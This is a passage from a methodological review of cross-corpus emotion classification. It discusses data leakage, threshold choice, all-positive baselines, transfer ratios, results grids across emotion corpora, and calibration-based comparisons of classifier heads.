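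Masking can't fix the zeros in single-label corpora. A tweet with the hashtag #anger may also be sad, but its label for sadness is 0 because the corpus allows only one emotion. That 0 may only mean that another emotion was stronger, whereas in a multi-label corpus it means that the annotators found no sadness, or not enough of it.

Bostan and Klinger changed how the classifier chose its labels when one corpus was single-label and the other multi-label. When the source was multi-label and the target single-label, they trained a yes-or-no classifier for each emotion and kept only the highest-scoring emotion. When the source was single-label and the target multi-label, they trained the same kind of classifiers but accepted every emotion that got a yes. This keeps all the texts, but single-label training data has no examples of texts with two emotions, so the classifiers are unlikely to predict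 two at once.

Piccolo and colleagues made all their corpora single-label by removing 5,237 texts that had more than one of the four emotions. Most of these texts came from SemEval-2018, so the removal changed that corpus far more than the others and presumably made it easier to classify. Öhman and Koufakou kept every text and treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, so their results depend on the thresholds for deciding yes or no.

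### Keeping test texts out of the training data

A cross-corpus test should use texts that the model has never seen. A random split doesn't ensure this, because the same text may occur twice in one corpus or in two corpora. One safeguard is to split by hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The researcher normalises each text, for example by ignoring capitals and extra spaces, then computes its hash and uses it to assign the text to the training, development or test part. Öhman and Koufakou split XED 80/10/10 in this way, and Klinger did the same for many corpora. Identical texts land in the same part of every corpus split by the same rule, so none can be used for training in one corpus and testing in another.

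Corpora with official splits don't follow the hashing rule, so Klinger also removes any test text that occurs in the training corpus. Hashing can also separate related texts, such as two sentences from one fairy tale that share characters and a plot, so Klinger keeps texts by the same author or from the same story together.

The most serious overlaps come from corpora that add new labels to existing texts. Klinger's collection includes CPM-TEC, which adds new annotations to tweets from TEC, and x-enVENT, which does the same for event descriptions from enISEAR, a newer English counterpart of ISEAR. EmoBank, a corpus with valence and arousal ratings, contains the headlines from the older corpus AffectiveText. The emotion part of TweetEval, one of Koufakou and colleagues' eleven corpora, is a reduced version of the SemEval-2018 data, so testing a model trained on SemEval-2018 on TweetEval would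 reuse many of its training tweets. Similarly, a pool that leaves out TEC but keeps CPM-TEC still contains tweets from TEC.

Exact matching by hash misses some of these copies because changing a single character changes the hash. A version with a deleted hashtag or a masked emotion word therefore looks like a new text. Where the corpora record the origin of each text, such as a tweet ID, comparing origins is safer.

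Duplicates within a corpus can also distort the comparison. If copies of a text end up in both the training and the test part, they can raise the native model's score and make transfer from other corpora look worse. Texts shared between source and target can make transfer look better. When Junqué de Fortuny merged identical texts in CARER, the corpus shrank from 416,809 texts to 393,819. CARER is a single-label corpus, but the label totals imply that about 14,800 of the remaining texts have two labels, because copies of the same text had been labelled differently.

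Leakage can also come from the model's earlier training. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-EMO, a multilingual encoder whose public version was already trained on SemEval-2018, so they tested it on only eight of their ten datasets. Klinger's pooled model includes a component that detects whether a text describes an event, and 327 of the 802 texts used to build it came from the test parts of the corpora. Klinger excluded these texts from the results but acknowledges that an indirect influence is possible.

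### Thresholds from the source or the target

In a multi-label test, each emotion needs a threshold, and the best one is rarely .5. To see why, write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (texts labelled positive + truly positive texts)

F1 for fear is twice the number of texts correctly labelled fearful, divided by the sum of the number labelled fearful and the number that are fearful. If a calibrated classifier gives a text a probability s of being fearful, labelling it fearful adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best possible F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014). If the best possible F1 is .50, the best threshold is .25. Because the best possible F1 depends on prevalence and on how hard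 the texts are, the best threshold differs between corpora even if the probabilities are accurate in both.

Researchers try many thresholds for each emotion on development texts and keep the one with the highest F1. If these texts come from the source corpus, the test measures the performance a user without target labels would get. Tuning on texts from the target corpus uses target labels, because F1 cannot be calculated without them. The model's weights stay the same, but one threshold per emotion has been fitted to the target corpus.

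The threshold can matter more than anything else in the design. Öhman and Koufakou took a model trained on XED and tested it on BRIGHTER. Its average F1 was .023 with thresholds from XED and .562 with thresholds from BRIGHTER's 115 development texts, although the model ranked the texts in exactly the same order. But new thresholds can't fix a poor ranking. On GoEmotions, the same model's F1 was .17 with either set of thresholds.

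One compromise uses several corpora but no target labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways to choose between versions of a model: by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, by average accuracy on training domains left out one at a time, or by accuracy on data like the test data, which it calls an oracle. Thresholds can be chosen in the same three ways. With the second, a researcher would look for a threshold that works on each corpus when the model has trained on the others, then apply it to the target. For tests that use an oracle, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test domains, because it is harder to fit a single setting to all of them than to one.

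### The all-positive baseline

A classifier that labels every text as fearful finds all the fearful texts, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the prevalence of fear, p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that assigns an emotion to every text gets an F1 of .04 if 2% of the texts express that emotion, .18 if 10% do and .67 if 50% do. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information about the texts maximises its expected F1 by labelling them all positive. An F1 of .50 is therefore a good result for a rare emotion, but for an emotion that half the texts express, it is worse than the score from labelling every text positive.

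Bostan and Klinger's in-corpus results for SSEC look quite different next to this baseline:

| Emotion | Prevalence in SSEC | F1 if every tweet gets the label | F1 of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 60% | .75 | .76 |
| sadness | 54% | .70 | .71 |
| disgust | 45% | .62 | .63 |
| joy | 42% | .60 | .67 |
| fear | 38% | .55 | .55 |
| surprise | 23% | .37 | .49 |

For four of the six emotions, the classifier does hardly any better than a baseline that labels every tweet with that emotion. It has still learned something, because when it predicts anger it is right 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline. However, it misses a quarter of the angry tweets.

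A threshold tuned on target data can be set so low that every text gets the label. In BRIGHTER's test set, 28.9% of the texts express surprise, so this would give an F1 of .45 for surprise without any knowledge of the texts. Some of the rise from .023 to .562 with target thresholds may come from assigning the label more often in this way.

For a single-label classifier, which can't give every text every label, the closest equivalent is to predict the most common emotion every time. If that emotion makes up a proportion p of the corpus, its F1 is 2p/(1+p) and the F1 for every other emotion is zero. With four emotions, the most common making up half the corpus, macro-F1 is .67/4, or .17.

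### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio accounts for how hard the target domain is by dividing the model's score there by the score of a model trained on that domain. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* gives an invented example in which a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. Models trained on those two domains score 80 and 70 on them, respectively. The drop is 15 points in both cases, but the transfer ratio is 75/80, or 94%, on the first and 75/70, or 107%, on the second.

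The transfer ratio also has weaknesses. If a transferred model has an F1 of .30 on a target where the native model has .50, its transfer ratio is .30/.50, or 60%. If a transferred model scores .22 on another target where the native model scores .20, the ratio is 110%. The second result looks much better, although the F1 is lower and neither model would be of much use. Ratios above 100% typically mean that the native model had too little training data. Klinger found 56 such ratios, mostly on small corpora, and reports medians, which a few extreme ratios hardly affect.

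The choice of thresholds can greatly change the transfer ratio. The native model for BRIGHTER scores .702 with thresholds from BRIGHTER, so the model trained on XED has a transfer ratio of 3% with its original thresholds and 80% with thresholds from BRIGHTER. The 3% figure compares a model that used no BRIGHTER labels with one that used them for both training and thresholds. It shows how much of the native model's score a user would keep by applying the XED model unchanged. The 80% figure is a better guide to how much of the native model's ability to recognise emotions the XED model has.

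The ratio also doesn't account for the baseline. If 30% of the target texts are fearful and the native model has an F1 of .60, labelling every text as fearful gives an F1 of .46 and a transfer ratio of 77%. A reader who sees only the ratio could mistake this for successful transfer.

### What to report

A report of a cross-corpus result should state:

- the source and target corpora, the number of texts in each, and whose emotion the labels describe;
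- the full label mapping, and what happened to texts with no label in the shared set;
- the treatment of unannotated labels and of texts with several emotions;
- the method of splitting, the number of shared texts removed, and any emotion corpora in the model's earlier training;
- the origin of the thresholds, and the number of target labels behind them;
- the F1 for each emotion, with its prevalence and the all-positive baseline;
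- the native model's score on the same texts and labels, and the size of its training set;
- the variation between training runs and, where there are several, between source corpora.

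## Studies that train on one corpus and test on many

Bostan and Klinger ran the first cross-corpus experiments on a broad range of emotion corpora. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on each of the twelve corpora with emotion categories in their 2018 collection, giving rare emotions extra weight, and tested each classifier on all twelve. When the training and test corpora were the same, they used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the corpus and testing on the remaining tenth, once for each tenth.

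Micro-F1 averaged .63 within a corpus and .24 over the 132 transfers from one corpus to another. The median transfer ratio was about 38%. Eight of the twelve corpora are enough to show how much the scores in the grid vary. The in-corpus scores are on the diagonal. Blogs contains sentences from blogs, DailyDialogs contains everyday conversations, Electoral-Tweets contains tweets about the 2012 US presidential election, and Emotion-Stimulus contains sentences that name an emotion and often its cause.

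| Trained on | Blogs | Daily-Dialogs | Tales | Electoral-Tweets | Emotion-Stimulus | ISEAR | SSEC | TEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | .76 | .74 | .53 | .31 | .22 | .25 | .15 | .17 |
| DailyDialogs | .59 | .71 | .51 | .28 | .13 | .23 | .19 | .12 |
| Tales | .54 | .58 | .54 | .26 | .32 | .23 | .30 | .14 |
| Electoral-Tweets | .30 | .33 | .15 | .31 | .15 | .22 | .27 | .20 |
| Emotion-Stimulus | .08 | .05 | .10 | .10 | .98 | .36 | .03 | .22 |
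| ISEAR | .12 | .07 | .09 | .17 | .32 | .64 | .36 | .27 |
| SSEC | .19 | .15 | .13 | .18 | .23 | .28 | .65 | .31 |
| TEC | .14 | .07 | .12 | .14 | .30 | .35 | .35 | .56 |

### High in-corpus scores and poor transfer

The Emotion-Stimulus classifier labels held-out sentences from its own corpus almost perfectly, but averages only .15 on the other eleven, the lowest figure for any source. The corpus was built to study the causes of emotions, using sentences that name the emotion outright. A typical one is "The guard stiffened in anger." A classifier can therefore label these sentences by learning little more than a short list of emotion words. Most angry people don't write the word "anger", so the list is of little use on their texts.

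The classifier did best on ISEAR and EmoInt, a corpus of tweets rated for the intensity of an emotion, scoring .36 on each. It did worst on SSEC (.03) and the headlines of AffectiveText (.01). Both are multi-label corpora, so the classifier presumably assigned no emotion where it found no emotion word. As with Emotion-Stimulus, training on EmoInt gave a high score on the same corpus (.88) and a low average on the others (.19). Bostan and Klinger attribute both high in-corpus scores to the corpora having been designed for other tasks.

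In-corpus scores can also be a poor guide to performance on more natural texts. *Towards Multimodal Emotion Recognition in German Speech Events in Cars* (2019) took classifiers trained on four emotion corpora and tested them on things people said in a car, with the labels joy, annoyance and insecurity. The ISEAR classifier had the second-best in-corpus micro-F1 of the four, .70, but the worst score on the speech, .35. The TEC classifier scored .73 in-corpus and .55 on the speech. A native model trained on the speech reached only .57, so the TEC classifier achieved about 96% of the native score and the ISEAR classifier about 61%.

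### The effect of neutral texts

In the 2018 grid, the classifier trained on Blogs beats the one trained on the test corpus itself on two corpora, DailyDialogs (.74 against .71) and CrowdFlower (.35 against .32). The two tie at .31 on Electoral-Tweets.

The DailyDialogs result probably has little to do with recognising emotions. Both Blogs and DailyDialogs have a "no emotion" label. Micro-F1 always lies between the lowest and highest F1 of the individual labels. The native classifier's F1 for the six emotions ranges from .13 for disgust to .51 for joy, so for its micro-F1 to reach .71, its F1 for "no emotion", the only other label, must be above .71. Its main fault is assigning emotions to text that has none, and when it assigns anger, it is right 12% of the time. A classifier that assigned emotions less often could beat it without being any better at telling anger from fear.

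The native models are weak on Electoral-Tweets and CrowdFlower, so a model trained on another corpus can match a native F1 of .31 and still perform poorly. Annotators of Electoral-Tweets chose from 19 emotions, which Bostan and Klinger reduced to Plutchik's eight, and the native F1 ranges from .18 for surprise to .42 for disgust, the most frequent label. CrowdFlower also has many merged labels, and Bostan and Klinger found it noisy when they read through it.

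Neutral texts affect scores across the whole grid. Only nine of the 132 transfers reach .50, and six of those are between Blogs, DailyDialogs and Tales. Tales must also have a neutral label of some kind, because none of its six emotions has an F1 above .34, yet the total is .54. Classifiers trained on the seven corpora that have only emotion labels, such as TEC and ISEAR, score between .04 and .15 on DailyDialogs. Because Bostan and Klinger kept the neutral texts in the test data, these classifiers presumably got all of them wrong.

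The other three transfers that reach .50 involve Grounded-Emotions, a corpus of tweets with only two labels, happy and sad. The classifier trained on it scores .63 on AffectiveText and .62 on SSEC, but these tests cover only joy and sadness, and labelling every text as both would have scored .67 and .65. The SSEC classifier scores .50 on Grounded-Emotions. Always answering "happy" would have scored .59, since 59% of those tweets are happy. That is also better than the .51 scored by the model trained on Grounded-Emotions itself.

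Bostan and Klinger concluded that DailyDialogs, Blogs, CrowdFlower and Tales are the more informative corpora to train on. The neutral label may account for most of their advantage. On the seven targets with purely emotional labels, the Blogs classifier averages .19 and the DailyDialogs classifier .16, while the classifiers trained on TEC, SSEC and ISEAR average between .31 and .35, excluding each classifier's own corpus. For a user whose texts are all emotional, the recommendation would have been nearly backwards.

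### Vocabulary similarity and pooled training

In Bostan and Klinger's study, similarity in vocabulary accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well classifiers transferred between corpora. They counted the 5,000 most common words in each corpus and compared the counts using the cosine, which equals 1 when two corpora use the words in the same proportions. The correlation between this similarity and the F1 score was .32, which gives .10 when squared.

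Some pairs go against the expectation. DailyDialogs is closer in vocabulary to the tweet corpora than to Blogs, but the Blogs classifier scores .74 on it and the TEC classifier .07. SSEC is the least similar of the tweet corpora to the others, but it is the best single source for TEC, scoring .31 there, ahead of EmoInt (.24) and CrowdFlower (.21), whose vocabulary is closest to TEC's. The neutral label explains the first case but not the second. The similarity measure is also crude, because words like "the" and "I", which carry little information about emotion, presumably dominate the counts. A better measure might predict transfer better.

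Bostan and Klinger also trained a classifier on all the corpora except the target. These pooled classifiers scored between .16 and .56 and averaged .38. Classifiers trained on a single source averaged .24. Picking the best single source for each target would raise that average to .48, but this is only possible with hindsight. Pooling therefore looks like a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which source to use.

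Bostan and Klinger concluded that training on all the corpora was not better than training on a selection for any target corpus. But the selection can be the target corpus itself, and a user with unlabelled texts has no labelled target corpus to train on. Training on the pool sometimes works better than training on any single outside corpus. Bostan and Klinger name DailyDialogs, Blogs and EmoInt as the easiest targets for the pooled classifiers, whose three highest scores were .56, .53 and .47. The pooled score on EmoInt must therefore be at least .47, while no classifier trained on a single outside corpus scores above .41 on it.

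Pooling worked worst on the multi-label corpora AffectiveText and SSEC, and on corpora such as CrowdFlower and Electoral-Tweets, where many original labels had been merged. The texts in these corpora have little in common, so the difficulty more likely comes from the labels.

Later researchers have reused the collection. *Improving the Generalizability of Text-Based Emotion Detection by Leveraging Transformers* (2022) took six corpora from it for transfer tests, including a version of ISEAR with 5,477 texts and five emotions. That version leaves out shame and guilt instead of counting them as sadness, so sadness makes up about 20% of the texts rather than 43%. Two studies that both take "ISEAR" from this collection may therefore be using different data.

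### Converting labels to a common space

A more radical way to deal with mismatched labels is to convert them all to positions in one space. Researchers at the Tecnológico de Monterrey tried this in *Evaluating the Effect of Emotion Models on the Generalizability* (2024). They trained linear, neural and BERT-based models on eight datasets and found that accuracy fell markedly when they tested a model on a dataset it had not been trained on. They then mapped the labels onto James Russell's circumplex, which arranges emotions in a circle by valence and arousal, and repeated the tests.

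Mapping emotion labels onto a circle noticeably raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The mapping can help where two corpora have different names for similar feelings, such as "joy" and "enthusiasm". It can also reduce accuracy, because anger and fear lie close together on the circle and a small error in placing them can put a text in the wrong category.

The results support the study's conclusion that the choice of emotion model affects measured performance, and that some of the improvements in the literature may come from that choice and not from better algorithms. They are weaker evidence that incompatible labels cause the drop in performance between datasets, because a new mapping also changes the number of categories and how common each one is. Either change can raise or lower accuracy even if the classifier recognises emotions just as well.

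### The 2026 grid

The largest grid so far is Klinger's, published eight years after Bostan and Klinger's. It includes 24 corpora from Klinger's group and 24 from others. The texts include tweets, headlines, conversations, fiction, poems, political speeches and descriptions of events. Klinger converted 130 original labels to eight emotion categories and "no emotion", leaving out labels such as pride and relief that fitted none of them.

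For each corpus with emotion categories, Klinger trained a bag-of-words model and fine-tuned the base versions of XLM-R and, for English, DeBERTa three times each. Some corpora record the emotions of more than one person, such as the reader of a headline and somebody mentioned in it. Klinger treated each perspective as a separate view of the corpus, which gives 39 views with emotion categories.

The average in-corpus macro-F1 over these 39 views is .52 for XLM-R. The highest score is again on Emotion-Stimulus, at .97. Scores on self-reported events are much lower when the emotion words are masked, at .59 on crowd-enVENT compared with .75 to .76 on ISEAR and a similar corpus. The lowest score, .17, is for predicting how readers react to headlines. The score on Tales is .81, far above the .54 in the 2018 grid, but the newer test uses five emotions and only sentences on which the annotators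 largely agreed, so comparing the two scores is a poor measure of progress in the models.

The transfer ratios below are medians over pairs of corpora, in percent.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Bag-of-words | XLM-R | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| categories, same kind of text | macro-F1 | 61 | 65 | 67 |
| categories, other kind of text | macro-F1 | | 53 | 57 |
| categories, other kind of text, English only | macro-F1 | 51 | 55 | 57 |
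| categories, German to English | macro-F1 | | 48 | |
| categories, English to German | macro-F1 | | 47 | |
| emotion components | macro-F1 | | 78 | 73 |
| valence and arousal | Pearson's r | | 86 | 90 |
| appraisals | Pearson's r | | 64 | 61 |

A typical XLM-R model keeps 65% of the native score on another corpus with the same kind of text (for example, from tweets to other tweets) and 53% on a different kind (from tweets to headlines or fiction). Most of the loss therefore occurs without any change in the kind of text.

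Even those 12 points may not be due to the texts alone, because corpora with the same kind of text often have similar labels too. ISEAR and several newer corpora of event descriptions, for example, all consist of self-reports for a given emotion. On the other hand, "the same kind of text" is a loose category that can cover both tweets about elections and tweets about birthdays.

Changing the language adds surprisingly little to the loss. Between English and German, XLM-R keeps 47 to 48%, only five or six points less than between different kinds of text in general. Klinger's German corpora include event descriptions, headlines, poems and political texts, so many of the English–German pairs presumably also differ in the kind of text, and the language itself may account for even less than five or six points. Such a small additional loss is plausible because XLM-R was pre-trained on both languages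 and represents similar English and German sentences in similar ways. A bag-of-words model trained on one language would recognise almost no words in the other.

In 56 cells of the grid, a model trained on another corpus beats the one trained on the test corpus itself. Such cases are rare, since 39 views allow up to 1,482 transfers for a single encoder. Most involve small test corpora, such as EmoTales, which contains sentences from folk tales, and EmoProgress, which contains dreams and customer-service dialogues. On a small test set, the weaker model can score higher by chance. Still, these cases show that training on a small corpus and testing on the same one does not always work better than training on a large corpus from elsewhere.

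Klinger tuned the thresholds on validation texts, presumably from the source corpus. Setting new thresholds on a few hundred labelled target texts may therefore recover some of the missing 35% or 47%, but the grid does not measure how much.

### Do stronger encoders transfer better?

When trained on one kind of English text and tested on another, the bag-of-words model keeps 51% of the native score, XLM-R 55% and DeBERTa 57%. These differences are small, given that only XLM-R and DeBERTa can use words missing from the training corpus.

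The percentages understate the benefit of a stronger encoder, because each is relative to a native model of the same type, and a better encoder raises that model's score too. Suppose the native bag-of-words model scores .40 on some corpus and the native DeBERTa model scores .55. At the median ratios, the transferred models would score about .20 and .31. The transferred DeBERTa model would be better by a noticeable 11 points, but its gap to its native model would also be larger, at .24 instead of .20.

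If unfamiliar words caused most of the loss, pre-training should have removed much of it, and DeBERTa would stay far more than six points above the bag-of-words model. Much of the remaining loss seems more likely to come from differences that pre-training can't remove, such as what annotators meant by "surprise" or how often they used the label. This evidence is indirect, though. A stronger encoder can also learn subtler dataset-specific cues, which could offset part of the benefit of a larger vocabulary.

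The design of a grid can affect transfer ratios more than the choice of encoder. In the 2018 grid, a bag-of-words model had a median transfer ratio of about 38%. In Klinger's grid, the ratios for bag-of-words models were 51% between different kinds of English text and 61% within one kind. This gap of at least 13 points is twice the gap between the weakest and strongest encoders in Klinger's grid. The two grids differ in their corpora, F1 averaging, thresholds and label mapping.

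### Valence, arousal and appraisals

Models that predict valence and arousal keep 86% (XLM-R) or 90% (DeBERTa) of the native score, far more than models that predict categories. Klinger measures valence and arousal with Pearson's r, which ignores some of the errors that F1 counts, so this difference does not show that numerical ratings mean the same thing everywhere and that categories do not.

Pearson's r divides the covariance of the true and predicted values by the product of their standard deviations:

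r = cov(true, predicted) / (sd(true) × sd(predicted))

Adding a constant to every prediction changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number changes the covariance and the product of the standard deviations by the same factor. So r stays the same in both cases.

Suppose five texts have true valences of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The predictions lie on a straight line with the true values, so r is a perfect 1, even though they are wrong by about one point on average. If texts below 2.5 count as unpleasant, the first two are unpleasant, but the model predicts at least 3.0 for both, so its F1 for unpleasant texts is zero.

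Valence predictions that are all too high or too close to the middle do not lower r. The same kind of error does lower F1 for a category model, and it can occur when the target corpus's annotators use a label more freely than the source's. The 86 to 90% for valence is therefore not directly comparable with the 53 to 65% for categories. A fairer comparison would use a measure such as AUROC for the categories, since it is also unaffected by a constant shift in the scores. Categories might still do worse on it. Öhman and Koufakou found that a fitted constant removes most of the mismatch in scale between emotion classifiers, but that transferred models lose 55% of native discrimination overall, which recalibration cannot restore. The choice of measure may therefore explain only part of the difference.

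The all-positive baseline has the opposite effect. It can give a weak category model a fairly high transfer ratio, whereas a valence model that has learned nothing has an r of about zero.

The comparison between appraisal models and valence and arousal models is more reliable, because both are scored with r. Appraisal models keep 64% (XLM-R) or 61% (DeBERTa), at least 20 points less than valence and arousal models. A shift in scale can't explain this, so the appraisal models must be losing more of their ability to tell high values from low ones. This may be because the words alone often show whether an event was pleasant, while whether the writer could have prevented it may depend on facts the text leaves out. The appraisals also differ between corpora. One corpus has five for events in Reddit posts, another has 24 for posts about COVID-19, and questions about "control" in two corpora may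 not measure the same thing.

These figures come from fewer corpora than those for categories. According to Klinger's descriptions, only five of the 48 corpora have valence ratings, and some of these have no arousal ratings. Only two corpora, one of tweets and one of literary passages, are labelled for emotion components such as bodily symptoms and facial expressions. The overall median for these two is 73 to 78%, but models keep 86 to 89% when trained on tweets and tested on literature, and only 60 to 68% in the other direction.

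### Why a grid can't identify the cause

Classifiers transfer poorly between Electoral-Tweets and SSEC, even though both corpora consist of tweets about a US presidential election and Bostan and Klinger describe both as labelled with Plutchik's emotions. The SSEC classifier scores .18 on Electoral-Tweets, compared with .31 for the classifier trained on that corpus. The Electoral-Tweets classifier scores .27 on SSEC, compared with .65 for the classifier trained on SSEC. Labelling every SSEC tweet with all six basic emotions would score .61.

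The elections were four years apart, so the candidates and the arguments had changed. Crowd workers labelled Electoral-Tweets, and experts labelled SSEC. The eight emotions in Electoral-Tweets come from a longer list, and each tweet has one label. A tweet in SSEC can have several labels, and each label needs only one annotator's vote. Anger accounts for 14% of the tweets in Electoral-Tweets and 60% in SSEC. Any of these differences could explain the low scores, but each cell of the grid gives only one score, which doesn't separate their effects.

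Even with more corpora, it is hard to tell why a model transfers badly, because the differences between corpora tend to occur together. Hashtag labels come with tweets, and self-reported labels mostly come with descriptions of events. If models transfer badly from tweets to event descriptions, the cause could be the style of the texts, the source of the labels, or the label frequencies, which researchers balance by asking for equal numbers of stories about each emotion. Even a grid of all 48 corpora has few pairs that differ in only one of these respects.

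Perspective is the only cause that Klinger's grid isolates, because one corpus of headlines has labels for both the readers' emotions and those of the people in the news. Even on the same headlines, a model trained on one perspective and tested on the other scores less than half as high as a model trained on that second perspective. To separate the remaining causes, researchers need to compare different classifiers' predictions on the same texts, as Öhman and Koufakou did to distinguish the effect of label prevalence from a real loss of discrimination.

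## Comparing classifiers on the same texts

Öhman and Koufakou used classifiers trained on GoEmotions, XED and BRIGHTER to score the same texts, which ruled out differences between texts. They studied the five emotions that all three corpora label: anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

In the same-input setup, one of two used, a single RoBERTa encoder processes every text, and three separate output layers, called heads, turn the encoder's representation of the text into probabilities. Each head is trained on the labels of only one corpus. Since all the heads start from the same representation, any difference between their scores for a text must come from what they learned. In the simplest design, a head's log-odds for fear are a weighted sum of the values in the representation, plus a constant. If two heads had the same weights but different constants, their log-odds for fear would differ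 by the same amount on every text.

In the transfer setup, Öhman and Koufakou trained a separate RoBERTa model on each of the three corpora and tested it on the other two. The heads can be compared without any labels, but only the transfer setup measures how well a model predicts the target corpus's labels. Six directions of transfer and five emotions give 30 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. These comparisons are far from independent because they all come from three pairs of corpora, so correlations across them are only descriptive.

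### Four levels of equivalence

Öhman and Koufakou distinguish four ways two classifiers' scores for the same emotion can be related. The table below shows invented scores for five texts, with one set from head A and four possible sets from head B. The scores are log-odds, so 0 is a probability of .5 and −4 is about .02.

| Text | Head A | Head B, constant shift | Head B, linear relation | Head B, increasing relation | Head B, different order |
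|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Under the constant shift, head B scores every text 3 higher than head A does. Head B gives three texts a probability above .5 and head A gives none, but adding 3 to head A's scores makes the two identical. Under the linear relation, head B's score is twice head A's plus 5, so a correction needs a slope as well as a constant. Under the increasing relation, head B's scores rise by 4 between texts 2 and 3 and by 1 elsewhere. A curve can fit these scores but a straight line cannot, and the texts stay in the same order. In the last column, text 1 moves from last place to second, so no correction that preserves head A's order can reproduce head B's scores.

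Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similar two orderings are. If d is the difference between a text's two ranks and there are n texts without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for the first three versions of head B. In the last version, head B ranks the texts 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5, counting from the bottom, so the squared rank differences add up to 14 and ρ is 1 − 84/120, or .3.

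### Fear: similar order, different level

On the same texts, one fear head flags 70.8% as fearful and another flags 7.6%, so their labels must differ on at least 63% of the texts. Yet their rankings of the texts by fear correlate at .897, which suggests that they differ mainly in how fearful a text must be to be flagged.

The 70.8% presumably comes from the BRIGHTER head, which learned from a corpus where fear is common. *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (Neumann, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of BRIGHTER's English training texts are labelled with fear. In XED, the share is between about 11% and 15%, depending on whether the total includes neutral lines.

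BRIGHTER's high figure has at least two possible sources: the choice of texts and lenient rules for labelling fear. According to Muhammad and colleagues, the English texts are personal stories from the AskReddit forum and sentences from a study of how people express emotion through the body. BRIGHTER's guidelines count anxiety and apprehension as fear, and a minority of raters can be enough for the label. GoEmotions puts anxiety and apprehension under nervousness, and Demszky and colleagues told raters to mark only emotions they were reasonably confident about. Either the texts or the rules could raise a classifier's scores while leaving their order much the same.

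### Surprise: a different order

For surprise, the rankings of the XED and BRIGHTER heads correlate at only .329. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranks near the 77th percentile for surprise under the XED head and the 5th under the BRIGHTER head. "After we moved, they stopped immediately" ranks near the 16th percentile under the XED head and the 89th under the BRIGHTER head.

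Noise from training probably doesn't explain the low correlation of .329. When Öhman and Koufakou compared XED heads from different training runs, the heads' rankings of the BRIGHTER texts for surprise correlated at .848 on average. Surprise is also not especially hard to predict in BRIGHTER, where the native model has an AUROC of .884.

They also compared the two rankings with BRIGHTER's labels. In the test set, 103 texts are in the top quarter for surprise under the BRIGHTER head and the bottom quarter under the XED head. BRIGHTER's annotators labelled 66 of them (64%) as surprise. Only 28 texts are in the opposite position, and one of those has the label. Across the whole test set, 28.9% of texts have it. So where the heads disagree most, the BRIGHTER head usually agrees with BRIGHTER's labels. It was trained to do so, but human readers did see surprise in many of the texts on which the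 heads disagree.

Different definitions of surprise may explain some of this. BRIGHTER's guidelines define surprise as "astonishment or unexpected events", so a sudden turn in a story can count even if nobody in it sounds astonished. XED's annotators had minimal instructions and saw single subtitle lines. Öhman and colleagues found that surprise in XED occurs much more often with anger, disgust, fear or sadness than with positive emotions. In GoEmotions, surprise is closer to the positive emotions.

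### Measuring errors in probability

F1 depends on a threshold and AUROC ignores the level of the scores. To measure errors in the probabilities themselves, Öhman and Koufakou used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the label y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A fearful text with a predicted probability of fear of .1 adds .81 to the sum of squared errors, and one with .6 adds .16. The excess Brier score is the transferred model's score minus the native model's on the same texts. It averages .112 over the 30 comparisons.

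The largest excess, .404, is for fear when the XED model labels BRIGHTER. This is the excess over the native model's Brier score, which cannot be negative, so the XED model's own score must be at least .404. Giving every text a probability of .5 would score .25. The XED model's fear probabilities are worse than that baseline, even though the XED and BRIGHTER heads' fear rankings correlate at .799.

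*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents a method for separating bad probabilities from bad ordering. Suppose a model gives four texts probabilities of .02, .05, .10 and .20, and the second and fourth are fearful, so the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1. The method replaces each score with a recalibrated probability that may never fall as the score rises. Because the labels fall from 1 to 0 between the second and third texts, the method pools those two and gives both their average, .5. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, .5, .5 and 1.

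The original probabilities have a Brier score of .388, the recalibrated ones .125, and a constant prediction equal to the prevalence, here .5, has a score of .25. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score, .388 − .125 = .263. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the constant prediction's, .25 − .125 = .125. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the constant prediction's score.

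For the transferred models, this decomposition splits the average excess of .112 into .088 from additional miscalibration and .024 from lost discrimination. Most of the excess therefore comes from errors in the level or scale of the predictions.

The same-input comparison supports the same conclusion. The more two heads' probabilities differ on the same texts, the larger the excess Brier score when a separately trained model transfers between those corpora (rank correlation .973). Öhman and Koufakou caution that this relationship is partly arithmetic. If the native model's probabilities were exactly right for every text, the expected excess would equal the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities.

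### Corrections that keep the order

They then tried six corrections, applying the same kind of correction to the native model each time so that the comparison stayed fair.

| Correction | What it uses from the target | Mean excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | .112 |
| shift from prevalences | prevalence in the training labels | .055 |
| EM | unlabelled texts | .122 |
| EM after calibration on the source | unlabelled texts | .125 |
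| fitted intercept | labelled texts | .031 |
| Platt scaling | labelled texts | .029 |
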